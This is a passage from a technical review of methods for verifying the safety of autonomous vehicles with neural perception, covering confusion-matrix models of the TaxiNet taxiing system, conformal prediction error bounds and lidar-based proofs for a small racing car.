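
The modelled aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and fails if it gets more than 8 m from the line or exceeds the 35° heading limit. There are two position classes on each side of the centre, and the aircraft can cross only one per move, so it needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. The likeliest way to do so is on the right:

| Move | Where the aircraft is | What the controller does | Probability |
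|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the centre line, pointing straight | Turns right | 0.266 |
| 2 | Right of centre, pointing right | Goes straight on | 0.199 |
| 3 | Far right, pointing right | Goes straight on | 0.172 |

Most of the first probability comes from the network reporting the position correctly but the heading as "left" (0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256). Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.91%. The same sequence on the left has a probability of only 0.006%, because the network recognises 96% of left headings but 52% of right headings, so the controller nearly always corrects a drift to the left. The researchers suggest the camera's position may explain the difference.

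They show their results as graphs. We calculated the numbers below from their published tables and code. The second column gives results with a run-time check that rejects suspicious images.

| Failure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turns too far within 3 moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 moves | 21% | 14% |
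| Turns too far within 29 moves | 25% | 13% |

A run ends at its first failure, so without the check nearly half of all runs fail within 29 moves. The figures are more useful for comparing designs and finding the errors that matter most, such as the false reports of a left heading, than for forecasting how often Boeing's aircraft would fail, because the model has only a handful of positions and headings and a single turn immediately moves the aircraft into the next position class.

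### What the run-time check contributes

The check applies rules to the values in the network's last layers. The researchers used 5,554 other images to find patterns of values that go with errors of more than 1 m or 5°. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after ten failures in a row. For this version, the researchers computed the confusion matrix from the passing images only.

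By our count, the check rejects 1,143 of the 3,333 images with a wrong heading class and 840 of the 7,775 with a correct one. It catches only about a third of the heading errors, but it more than halves the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves, because leaving that soon takes three bad commands in a row and the check makes each one less likely.

Catching more errors usually means rejecting many more good images. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for networks that locate objects in three dimensions. The strongest version had a false-alarm rate of 50% when it caught 80% of the failures, and 76% when it caught 95%. At 99%, every version had a false-alarm rate of at least 92%, which is too high for a vehicle to stop at every alarm and still make progress.

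### Choosing a controller to suit the errors

The same kind of model can help engineers design the controller. TaxiNet's "heading left" outputs are correct in only 2,010 of 4,360 cases, so an engineer might program the controller to go straight when the perception output is "on the centre line, heading left". This change removes most of the needless right turns but, by our calculation, raises the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves from 0.91% to 2.9%, because an aircraft that really is heading left now often fails to turn back.

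DeepDECS, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, automates the search by using probabilistic model checking to find a controller that meets the requirements despite the network's errors. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends it to changing surroundings by measuring the errors of an updated network and computing a new controller while the robot is in service. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) adapts the approach to perception that outputs a set of possible states instead of a single one. There, α gives the probability of each set, and the model checker analyses a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

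### How much do more images help?

A confusion matrix comes from a limited number of images, so its probabilities are only estimates. The network misread 211 of 1,972 right headings as left, or 10.7%, but the true rate could easily be between 9.3% and 12.1%. The researchers therefore used a tool called FACT to compute a confidence interval for the whole system's failure probability from the counts. They plotted intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and these were narrower with the run-time check.

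FACT couldn't analyse more than three moves within two hours. The researchers left out errors that never occurred in the data, such as reporting a left heading as right, because including them slowed one test from 6 to 141 seconds and barely changed the result. An error that never occurred in 2,101 images could still have a true rate of about 0.14%.

By our rough calculation, sampling error alone puts the 0.91% figure between 0.8% and 1.0%, so more images of the same kind would change it very little. The larger uncertainty is whether these images represent what the aircraft will see. The analysis assumes that they do and that the distribution of images never changes.

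### Bright days and dark days

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues tested this by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network classified the heading correctly in 964 bright images and as left in 44. For the same position and heading in the dark, it was wrong more often than right, with 499 images classified correctly and 621 classified as left.

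They then computed the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps. They assumed that the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and used the worst-case starting states for the remaining probability.

| Light | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright for all 40 steps | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark for 20 | 32.3% |
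| Dark for 20 steps, then bright for 20 | 36.8% |
| Dark for all 40 steps | 55.1% |
| Drawn again at random for every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of using a single confusion matrix for all the images. It is close to the average of the all-bright and all-dark results, weighted by the share of images in each group, which we estimate at 33%. The result is fairly accurate as an average, but it does not show the 18-fold difference between bright and dark conditions. An airline that operates mostly at night would badly underestimate its risk if it relied on this result.

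Since nobody knows in advance when the light will change, Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for any order of conditions. Suppose that a stretch of 20 steps fails with a probability of at most ε in any light on the list, provided the aircraft's starting distribution meets some condition φ. Suppose also that the aircraft that survive the stretch meet φ again. Then the probability of a failure within k stretches is at most

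1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε = 2% and ten stretches, this is 18%. The bound assumes that errors within a stretch are independent from one image to the next.

### Five errors in a row

A Markov chain of this kind draws the error at each step separately. But successive images from a real camera are nearly the same, so whatever causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the next.

Suppose a network misreads 10% of images and five errors in a row cause a crash. If the errors are independent, the probability that the next five images are all wrong is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If a single patch of glare causes all five errors, the probability can be as high as 10%, which is 10,000 times greater. If each error has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%. The confusion matrix is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which one applies.

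The taxiing result depends heavily on this assumption. The 0.91% is the product of 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172. If one lasting condition, such as low sun, can cause all three bad commands, the probability could be as high as 17% with the same confusion matrices. The run-time check depends on the assumption too. If images are independent, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about three in 100 million. But if the check rejects an image because of the light, it will probably reject the next nine too, and the aircraft will stop far more often than the model predicts.

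Dependence between errors can also make the matrix unrepresentative. It describes the average image from the far right of the taxiway, but an aircraft usually gets there because the network has just misread several images, so conditions are probably worse than average.

Assuming that errors are independent can make a system look more dangerous than it is. Suppose each image has a 10% chance of an error, and a single error is enough to cause a crash. Over five images, the probability of a crash is 41% if errors are independent, but only 10% if they always occur together. The assumption is most misleading for systems that rely on later images to correct earlier mistakes, as most steering systems do.

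One remedy is to add the cause of the errors to the state. A chain with "glare" and "no glare" states can have a different error rate in each, and glare can persist from step to step. Errors then only need to be independent once we know whether there is glare. However, engineers need continuous recordings to estimate how long glare lasts, because separate images don't contain that information.

### Errors that depend on distance

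A single confusion matrix is also too coarse for networks that detect objects, because distant objects are harder to recognise, so Badithela and colleagues compute a separate matrix for each range of distances. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* also replaces object classes with statements that matter to the controller, such as "there is a pedestrian". If three people are waiting at a crossing and the network detects two, an ordinary matrix includes an error, although the car stops either way. Leaving out such harmless errors makes the computed risk less pessimistic.

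The chapter also finds that detecting as many pedestrians as possible doesn't always make the system more likely to meet its requirements. In its example, the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. A detector tuned to miss no pedestrians raises more false alarms, and each needless stop violates the second requirement.

Mitra and colleagues describe PACTI, a tool that computes how accurate perception must be for the whole system to succeed as often as engineers specify. It expresses this requirement as a probabilistic contract that engineers can compare with a measured confusion matrix.

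### Intervals instead of single probabilities

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a matrix for each distance range can give an unsafe answer. It corrects two errors in the older method, which treats measured frequencies as true probabilities and assumes that the probability of detection is constant within each range.

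For the first problem, they replace each frequency with a confidence interval. To be 95% confident that all of, say, 20 intervals are correct, they compute each at 99.75% confidence. More images don't solve the second problem. In one of their tests, a simulated detector has a 62% chance of detecting an obstacle at 30 m and a 38% chance at 40 m. Measurements over the whole range average about 50%, which is too optimistic for a car at 40 m. They estimate how much the probability changes across the range, here 24 percentage points, by fitting a smooth curve to the data, and widen the interval by that amount on both sides.

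The model checker then uses the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. A model with such intervals is called an interval Markov decision process, and it also covers uncertainty about the vehicle's position within a cell.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator on a car that uses the YOLO11 detector to brake for a parked Toyota Prius. The car started 50 m away at 20 m/s and crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so its true probability of staying safe was between 30% and 38%. The new method's intervals contained this whole range for every width of distance bin, while the older method's intervals never contained the true value.

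The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve does not understate how much detection changes within a bin, and that the images are independent. The 181,000 images used to build the model came from only 500 drives. By our estimate, a bin 5 m wide contains about nine images from each drive. If those nine are nearly identical, the confidence intervals should be about three times as wide. The drives were also at a steady 6 m/s, whereas the braking tests started at 20 m/s.

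### Checking the model in a new place

A model of perception errors from one environment may not fit another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build a similar interval model, collect new data where the vehicle will operate, and use Bayesian statistics to compute how likely the new error probabilities are to lie within the old intervals. The guarantee has two parts, the probability that the model still applies and the probability of success if it does.

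In a simulated task without a camera, a vehicle had to reach a target whose position it could measure only roughly. It succeeded in all 1,000 runs, although the model guaranteed only a 58% chance of success. When conditions stayed the same, the method gave a 65% to 78% chance that the model still applied. Adding a large constant error to the measurements reduced that chance to zero.

This was an easy test, since even the smallest of those constant errors made half the runs fail. Peper and colleagues left out smaller errors because they couldn't tell whether the old model still covered them. Their figure is also the median over all states, so the model could be wrong in almost half of them without lowering it. The theorem uses a stricter measure, which they found impractical because some states had too little data.

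Another test used a car that has to climb a hill and estimates its position from noisy images. In the model, the car was guaranteed a 99.91% chance of reaching the top, but from a starting point only about four steps away at full speed. Like the taxiing model, this model draws a new environment at every step, so the guarantee doesn't cover a disturbance that lasts for several images.

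## Can measured errors bound future errors?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses measured errors to calculate a bound on a new error that holds with a chosen probability. Unlike most confusion-matrix models, it can handle errors that depend on each other from one step to the next. Engineers need to know the ground truth only while they collect the data.

### The 950th of 999 errors

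Engineers run perception on N labelled examples that they didn't use for training, which they call calibration data, and sort the N errors from smallest to largest. Let α be the probability of failure that they accept. The bound is the error with rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 999 and α = 0.05, this is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If the 950th smallest error is 0.4 m, the next error will be at most 0.4 m with a probability of at least 95%.

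We can see why by adding the new error to the list, which then has 1,000 entries. If the new error differs from the others only in having come last, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case it can't be larger than the 950th smallest old error.

The argument assumes only that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. This holds for errors drawn independently from the same source, but not for errors from a lens that gets dirtier every day, because the newest error is then probably one of the largest.

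*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) states that a finite bound requires N ≥ (1 − α)/α measured errors, which is at least 19 for α = 0.05. With only 18, the formula sets the bound at the 19th smallest error, which does not exist, so the bound is infinite.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 19 errors, the bound is the largest one, and there is a 13.5% chance that it covers less than 90% of new errors. With 999 errors, the share of new errors covered is almost always between 93% and 97%. Engineers who want to be 99% confident that their bound covers at least 95% of new errors can use a higher-ranked error as the bound. For 999 errors ranked from smallest to largest, one of the survey's formulas gives the 981st instead of the 950th.

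### A hundred steps in a row

Errors within a run of a control loop are not exchangeable, because each error affects what the camera sees next. But Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* that complete runs are exchangeable if each one starts afresh. Engineers can therefore collect N runs of, say, 100 steps each and calibrate a separate bound for each step.

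Any of the 100 bounds can fail, and in the worst case their failure probabilities add up. To keep the total at 5%, each bound may fail with probability at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005. A finite bound then needs at least 0.9995/0.0005 = 1,999 calibration runs. With exactly 1,999 runs, the bound for each step is the largest error measured at that step.

Adding the error probabilities for each step gives a valid upper bound on the probability of any error during a run, whether or not the errors are independent. The bound is loose when errors tend to occur together. If glare causes errors at steps 40 to 60, for example, the sum counts that one run 21 times.

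The remedy is to give each run a single score, its largest error. The 950th smallest of 999 such scores bounds every error in a new run at once, with a probability of at least 95%. Nineteen runs are enough for a finite bound at this probability, however long the runs are, and the errors within a run can depend on each other in any way.

With a single maximum, the worst moment of a run sets the bound for all the others, even where errors are smaller. Cleaveland and colleagues instead multiply the error at each step t by a weight w(t) before taking the maximum. If C is the bound on this weighted score, the bound at step t is C/w(t), which can be tight at some steps and loose at others. They choose the weights on a separate set of runs, because choosing them on the calibration runs would break exchangeability.

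The bounds were tested on networks that predict where pedestrians will walk and how high a fighter jet will fly. The target was for the bounds to hold in 95% of new runs. The weighted bounds held in 95.6% of runs for pedestrians and 95.3% for the jet. Separate bounds for each step exceeded the target, at 99.5% and 99.3%, but they were larger.

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, bound the error of a state estimate using the maximum error from each run. Their simulated vehicle avoids obstacles with noisy position measurements, and the bound from 500 runs is 0.074. The controller treats every obstacle as larger by this amount, plus an allowance for how much the error can grow between measurements. The allowance in the example is too small, because it lets the error grow by only 0.0146 per second, while disturbances can change the velocity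 error alone by 0.1 per second. We estimate that a correct allowance would raise the total only slightly, to about 0.084.

### Bounds that depend on the state

Perception errors often depend more on the vehicle's state, such as its position or speed, than on how long it has been moving. For example, images blur at high speed, and lidar beams reflect badly at certain angles. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into a few regions and calibrates one error bound for each.

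A run's score in a region is the largest error measured while the run was in that region. The regions' failure probabilities must add up to α, but there are far fewer regions than steps, so each region can have a larger share. With seven regions and equal shares, each region needs at least 139 runs for a finite bound, compared with 1,799 for each of 90 separate steps.

A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries. It starts with many random divisions, keeps the best half, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. A division scores well if its bounds are tight in the regions the vehicle visits most. Early steps count for more because an error near the start of a run enlarges every later reachable set. As with the weights, the search uses its own set of runs.

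The bounds then go into an ordinary reachability analysis. In a region with bound η, the analysis assumes that perception can output any value within η of the true value. The resulting sets contain every run in which no error exceeds its bound, so they contain at least 95% of runs if α = 0.05. The method needs no model of the camera, but it needs correct equations for the vehicle's motion.

When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the analysis has to follow a separate branch for each region, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) limits this growth by grouping branches whose sets have nearby centres and enclosing each group in one larger set. The analysis remains sound, but the larger sets contain more unreachable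 states. This version also lets the regions have unequal shares of α, so a region with large errors can have a larger share and a tighter bound.

### Mountain Car and a racing car

Mountain Car is a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must roll back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 pixel greyscale image. A single image doesn't show speed, so Waite and colleagues gave the controller the true velocity. With seven regions and 95% confidence, the widest reachable set in 90 steps was 0.115 units, on a track 1.8 units long. Cleaveland and colleagues' time-based bounds gave 0.225. Seven regions of equal size gave 0.203, so most of the improvement came from where the boundaries were placed.

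Geng and colleagues repeated this with a wider range of starting positions and added a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car, whose equations come from earlier lidar proofs. The car drives around a corner for 50 steps, or five seconds. A network and a filter use 21 lidar distances to estimate its heading and position relative to a reference path. Most of the large errors occur near the corner.

The table compares the smallest reachable sets that each method produced at 95% confidence. For Mountain Car, the size is the sum of the sets' widths over all steps. Coverage is the share of 2,000 new runs in which every error stayed within its bound.

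| Example | Bounds | Size of reachable sets | Coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | Time-based | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time-based | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the sets are 21% smaller but take five times as long to compute. With only two or three regions, they are larger than the best time-based ones. For the racing car, the areas differ by a negligible half a percent, and the proved distance from the nearest wall is slightly better, at 20.95 cm compared with 19.82 cm. The 97.5% coverage is higher than the method needed, so tighter bounds may be possible.

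Coverage slightly below 95% doesn't contradict the guarantee, since the calibration and test runs are both random samples. However, each row of the table is the best of several attempts. If an engineer computes a dozen reachable sets and keeps the smallest, the calibration data influences the choice, which weakens the guarantee a little. The 2,000 new runs provide a check on this.

Most of the branches in the racing car analysis came from the car's controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. Whenever the reported error could be on either side of zero, the analysis had to follow both commands. Allowing at most 25 branches per step instead of 300 cut the computing time from 213 to 49 hours, but the proved distance from the wall fell from 21 cm to 9 cm. With a limit of 100, the analysis took 109 hours and still proved a distance of 21 cm.

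### Which runs does the 95% cover?

The guarantee covers a run drawn at random in the same way as the calibration runs, with the same distribution of starting states, the same controller and the same surroundings. Up to one run in 20 may leave the reachable sets, and the guarantee doesn't limit what happens in a run that does.

Like average conformance, the 95% can hide a place where perception always fails, as long as few enough runs begin there. Both the starting states and the images are sampled here. Ma and colleagues' guarantee also depends on sampled starting states, but for each one it covers every image their generator can produce.

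A smaller α helps only if there is enough calibration data. To set α at one failure in a million runs, engineers would need at least 999,999 calibration runs.

### When the controller changes

An error bound measured with one controller may not hold for another, because a different controller takes the vehicle to different states, where the camera takes different pictures. This is a problem when engineers use the bound to design the controller. Suppose they measure perception errors of up to 0.4 m and make the car keep further from the kerb to allow for them. The car now has a new controller, and its perception errors may exceed 0.4 m.

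*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. A vehicle starts at a position x between 0 and 1 and is safe while x is at least 0. In the engineers' model, the command u is the vehicle's speed. The real speed is −(1 + x)u, so the vehicle moves in the opposite direction. The calibration controller always commands −0.3, which happens to move the real vehicle away from the edge at x = 0, so every run is safe. The runs last two seconds, and in 90% of them the model's speed error never exceeds 1.34. A controller that allows for an error of this size has to command at least 0.84, which moves the vehicle away from the edge in the model but drives the real vehicle over it in every run.

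This example concerns errors in a model of motion, but a perception bound depends on the controller in the same circular way. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the circle by changing the controller in small steps and paying for each change. If r is the current safety margin and q the bound measured with it, the next margin r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|

where κ limits how much the error can grow per unit of change in the margin. With r = 2, q = 1.5 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid margin is about 1.62.

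In a simulated maze, a bound calibrated only once held in 66.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating after every change, without the extra term, raised this to 87.2%, and including the term raised it to 99.8%. The vehicle stayed safe in every run with all three methods, even though the first two missed the target.

κ is hard to find. The value given by its general formula grows exponentially with the length of the run. For a camera, the formula would also require a limit on how quickly perception error changes from one state to the next, and Dean and colleagues could only estimate that limit by sampling.

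A simpler remedy is to stop changing the controller and test the final version on new runs, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) proposes. If 1,000 new runs all stay safe, its formula gives 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of such runs are safe.

Dividing the state space into regions may also help. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) assumes that errors within a small region stay roughly the same whichever controller brought the vehicle there, and enlarges each region's bound to allow for any remaining change. This assumption is plausible for the error on a single image, but Waite and colleagues score a region by the largest error during a visit, so a controller that stays there longer has more chances to encounter a large error. They leave changes of controller to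 future work.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that a more cautious vehicle also changes how the people and vehicles around it behave, which makes the old runs less representative.

### When the surroundings change

Engineers choose the controller, but they don't choose the weather. A formula in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to a different problem, shows what a change can cost. If no event's probability differs by more than ρ between calibration and use, the bound holds with a probability of at least

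1 − α − ρ

Suppose engineers calibrate in clear weather with α = 0.05, and 10% of later runs take place in fog. Then ρ is at most 0.1, and the bound holds in at least 85% of runs. If every run takes place in fog, ρ can be 1, and the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold in any of them.

One correction gives more weight to the calibration runs that are more likely under the new conditions. It requires knowing how much more likely each run has become, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes is very hard to evaluate for high-dimensional data. The paper starts from a safe controller and limits how far a new one can depart from it, so that the ratio of each run's new likelihood to its old one stays below a chosen value. Designers cannot limit changes in the weather, such as fog, in the same way.

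*When Environments Shift* (2026) instead uses a robust form of conformal prediction, which enlarges the bound to cover a set of possible changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that such methods require knowing that set exactly.

In their Mountain Car experiment, Geng and colleagues trained the network on sharp images, then used blurred ones for both calibration and testing. They present this as a test under changed conditions. It shows that the method works with a network badly suited to its images, which conformal prediction allows anyway, but it doesn't test what happens if the blur appears only after calibration. The sim-to-real gap is also a change that comes after calibration, and Waite and colleagues leave it to future work.

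Adaptive methods adjust the bound during operation when errors are larger than expected. Cleaveland and colleagues consider them insufficient for safety-critical systems because their guarantees are weaker and hold only in the long run. They are also hard to apply to perception, since a vehicle on the road normally can't measure its own errors.

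## Does lidar make verification easier?

A lidar sends out a laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

A lidar calculates distance by multiplying an echo's travel time by the speed of light and dividing by two, because the pulse travels to the surface and back. An echo from a wall 5 m away arrives after about 33 nanoseconds. *PESTO* (Yamamoto, Marchi and Tabuada, 2026) defines a scan as a set of pairs, each containing a distance and the direction in which the sensor measured it. The definition doesn't include colour, paint or sunlight. Anyone who knows where the walls are can therefore predict an ideal scan without describing what the walls look like, whereas a camera model has to include their appearance.

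### One ray in a corridor

Suppose a car drives along a straight corridor at a distance d from the left-hand wall. One ray leaves the car to the left, at an angle ψ to the direction of the corridor. The ray, the wall and the shortest line from the car to the wall form a right-angled triangle, so the ray's range r satisfies r sin ψ = d, or

r = d / sin ψ

The angle ψ is the car's heading plus the ray's fixed angle on the sensor. If the car is 0.75 m from the wall, the lidar measures 1.50 m along a ray at ψ = 30° and 4.32 m along one at ψ = 10°. For a wall straight ahead at distance D, the measured range is r = D / cos ψ.

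The division makes the lengths of shallow rays sensitive to the car's heading. If the car turns by 1°, the 10° ray can lengthen from 4.32 m to 4.79 m, while a ray perpendicular to the wall changes by about 0.1 mm.

Predictable scans help with other methods too. Mitra and colleagues describe LOCUS, which learns a safety condition directly on lidar scans and so has to predict the next scan from the current one. They consider this prediction practical for lidar and much harder for cameras.

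### A robot that never turns

If the robot's heading is fixed, sin ψ is a constant and the range depends linearly on the robot's position. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) built a verification method on this fact in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*. Their robot moves among straight-edged obstacles on a flat floor and always faces the same way, as a quadrotor can.

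The whole scan is linear in any region where each ray hits the same edge from every position. To find these regions, the method starts at each corner of each obstacle and draws a line backwards along each ray direction until it meets something. When the robot crosses one of these lines, one of its rays switches from one edge to another. The lines and the obstacle edges divide the floor into these regions.

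With 12 corners, 8 rays gave 137 regions, 120 rays gave 23,347, and 298 rays gave 142,487, which took 87 seconds to compute. The number of regions grows roughly with the square of the number of rays, as one would expect from lines that cross each other, although Sun and colleagues call the growth exponential.

Inside a region, everything is linear except the network's ReLUs, and each ReLU is linear once we know whether it is on or off. For each pair of regions, a solver checks whether the network can steer the robot from the first to the second in one step. This gives a graph of possible transitions, like the one between cells in the taxiing example. Tracing the transitions backwards from the obstacles finds every region from which the robot could collide, and the remaining regions are safe starting points.

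The ReLUs in a 32-ReLU network can form 4.3 billion on-off patterns, but only 11 could occur in the region that Sun and colleagues tested. Ruling out the others in advance made the later checks hundreds of times faster or more. This preparation took much longer for deeper networks. For one region, it took 43 seconds with 102 units in one layer, 293 seconds with 102 units in two layers, and three and a half hours with only 62 units in three layers.

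Sun and colleagues time these steps separately and don't report a complete safe set for any workspace. They also assume a perfect lidar and leave uncertainty in its readings to future work.

### A racing car with 21 rays

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, let the heading change. They verified a one-tenth-scale racing car that drives through corridors with right-angle turns. An end-to-end controller reads the lidar distances ten times a second and sets a steering angle of up to 15° either way. The throttle is constant and gives a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The conformal analysis in the previous section later reused the equations from *Case Study*.

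A full scan from this lidar has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. Ivanov and colleagues used 21, 41 or 61 of them and capped every reading at 5 m, because their unit was unreliable beyond that. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries commands in simulation and receives rewards, here for not crashing and for steering gently.

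The car starts somewhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the corridor and drives for seven seconds, which takes it through one turn. The proof has to show that the car never comes within 30 cm of a wall.

The verification tool, Verisig, rewrites the network as a hybrid system, a set of differential equations that can switch between modes. It combines this system with the equations for the car and the lidar, and a second tool, Flow*, computes the reachable sets. The lidar adds many mode switches. Near the turn there are four walls, and if the car's computed position is uncertain, a ray might hit either of two of them, so Verisig has to follow both cases. To keep the uncertainty small, Ivanov and colleagues cut the starting strip into pieces 5 mm wide and verified each one separately. Where the proof failed, they tried 2 mm and then 1 mm pieces.

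| Training | Units per layer | Rays | Networks proved safe | Width of pieces | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 2 mm | 1.1 hours |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 5 mm | 1.3 to 2.4 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 5 mm | 1.0 to 1.7 hours |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 of 1, except for 2 of its 100 pieces | 2 mm | 3.3 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
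| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – | – |

By our calculation, each of the seven complete proofs took between 42 and 115 hours of processor time, though the pieces could run in parallel. In nearly all cases without a proof, Verisig was still running after ten hours on a 1 mm piece, and in one case the software crashed.

The network took only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went to modeling the car's motion and especially the lidar. The formula for a single ray is simple, but evaluating it for dozens of rays with an uncertain heading became the bottleneck. Even 41 rays make up less than 4% of the full scan.

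### The same car in a real corridor

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car in a corridor with the same dimensions. They ran each of the twelve 21-ray networks ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the corridor unmodified. The table gives separate totals for the networks that had a complete proof and those that didn't.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified corridor |
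|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 109 of 120 (91%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |
| The 7 proved safe | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| The 5 without a proof | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

The extra crashes came from reflected rays. A shiny surface can reflect the pulse away from the sensor, so that no echo returns and the lidar detects nothing. A wall 1 m away then gives a reading of 5 m, and the controller may steer into the apparent gap. Some of these faults remained after the researchers covered the surfaces, and they still caused crashes.

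With one of the networks that had a complete proof, the car crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified corridor. The proof can still be correct, because it shows only that the car is safe if every ray follows the formula, and some rays in that corridor didn't. A proof of local robustness would not have covered those rays either, since a reflected ray can be wrong by several metres.

When the surfaces were covered, networks with and without a proof did equally well, so Ivanov and colleagues' counts don't support their claim that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour. The training algorithm mattered far more in the unmodified corridor, where the TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG networks in 22 of 60.

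The effort a proof required may have been a better guide to a network's safety in the unmodified corridor than the proof itself. The five networks that Verisig could prove safe in 5 mm pieces each had nine safe runs out of ten there. The two that needed 2 mm pieces had zero and two safe runs. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network which needs smaller pieces reacts more strongly to small changes in its input. This is plausible, but two of the DDPG networks that Verisig couldn't prove safe at all had eight safe runs each.

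The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays around the turn. Of the four networks they tested this way, the worst was safe in 24% of runs and the best in 83%. They tried but failed to train a network that could handle missing rays.

### Learning which rays go missing

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) kept the ideal formula and added a learned model of the reflections. They used 115 recorded runs from the 2019 trials. The recordings contain scans but no positions, so they first estimated the car's positions with a filter that tries many candidates and keeps those that fit the scan. They then compared each ray's measured range with its ideal range and labelled the ray faulty if the difference exceeded a threshold.

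A classifier network learned to predict these labels from the car's position, its heading and the ideal scan. In the model, a ray reads 5 m if the classifier marks it and keeps its ideal range otherwise. Waite and colleagues chose a classifier over an image-style generator because a reflection makes the reading jump. A generator's output changes continuously, so it would also produce the readings in between, and the verifier would have to handle them.

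The paper also describes a denoiser, a small network trained to reconstruct the ideal scan from the faulty one before the controller receives it.

The largest classifier labelled every ray correctly in 100% of the scans. The proof uses a smaller one that did so in 87%, presumably because Verisig couldn't handle a larger one. With this smaller model, 92% of simulated runs of the controller chosen for the proof were safe without the denoiser, close to the nine out of ten in the real corridor. For another controller, the model greatly overestimated safety, with 88% of runs safe in simulation and four out of ten in reality.

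The proof covers the same 20 cm strip and a similar turn. Verisig had to split the strip into 8,236 pieces, most of them 0.025 mm wide. Each piece took about three hours on average, for a total of 2.8 years of processor time, compared with about 90 hours for the same controller in 2019. Missing rays are the main reason for the increase. When the car's position is uncertain, the classifier may or may not mark a ray as missing, and each possibility needs its own branch.

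The result is a proof that the car with its denoiser gets round the corner despite the modelled reflections. How much this says about the real corridor is less clear:

- Waite and colleagues trained on all 115 runs and kept none for testing, so the 87% describes scans the classifier had already seen.
- The model assigns one fixed pattern of missing rays to each position and heading, whereas real reflections may differ from one run to the next.
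- The proof covers one controller and one turn, with the car initially pointing exactly along the corridor. Another corridor would need new recordings.
- Nobody drove the real car with the denoiser. Waite and colleagues leave that to future work, along with adding a statistical bound on the noise model's error to the proof.

### From a few rays to a point cloud

The racing car's lidar scans a single horizontal plane. The lidars on full-size self-driving cars typically stack dozens of beams vertically and return about 100,000 points per rotation. The formula for one ray still works in three dimensions, but only if somebody has described every surface the ray could hit. That is feasible for four flat walls but harder for a street with cyclists, hedges and parked cars of many shapes.

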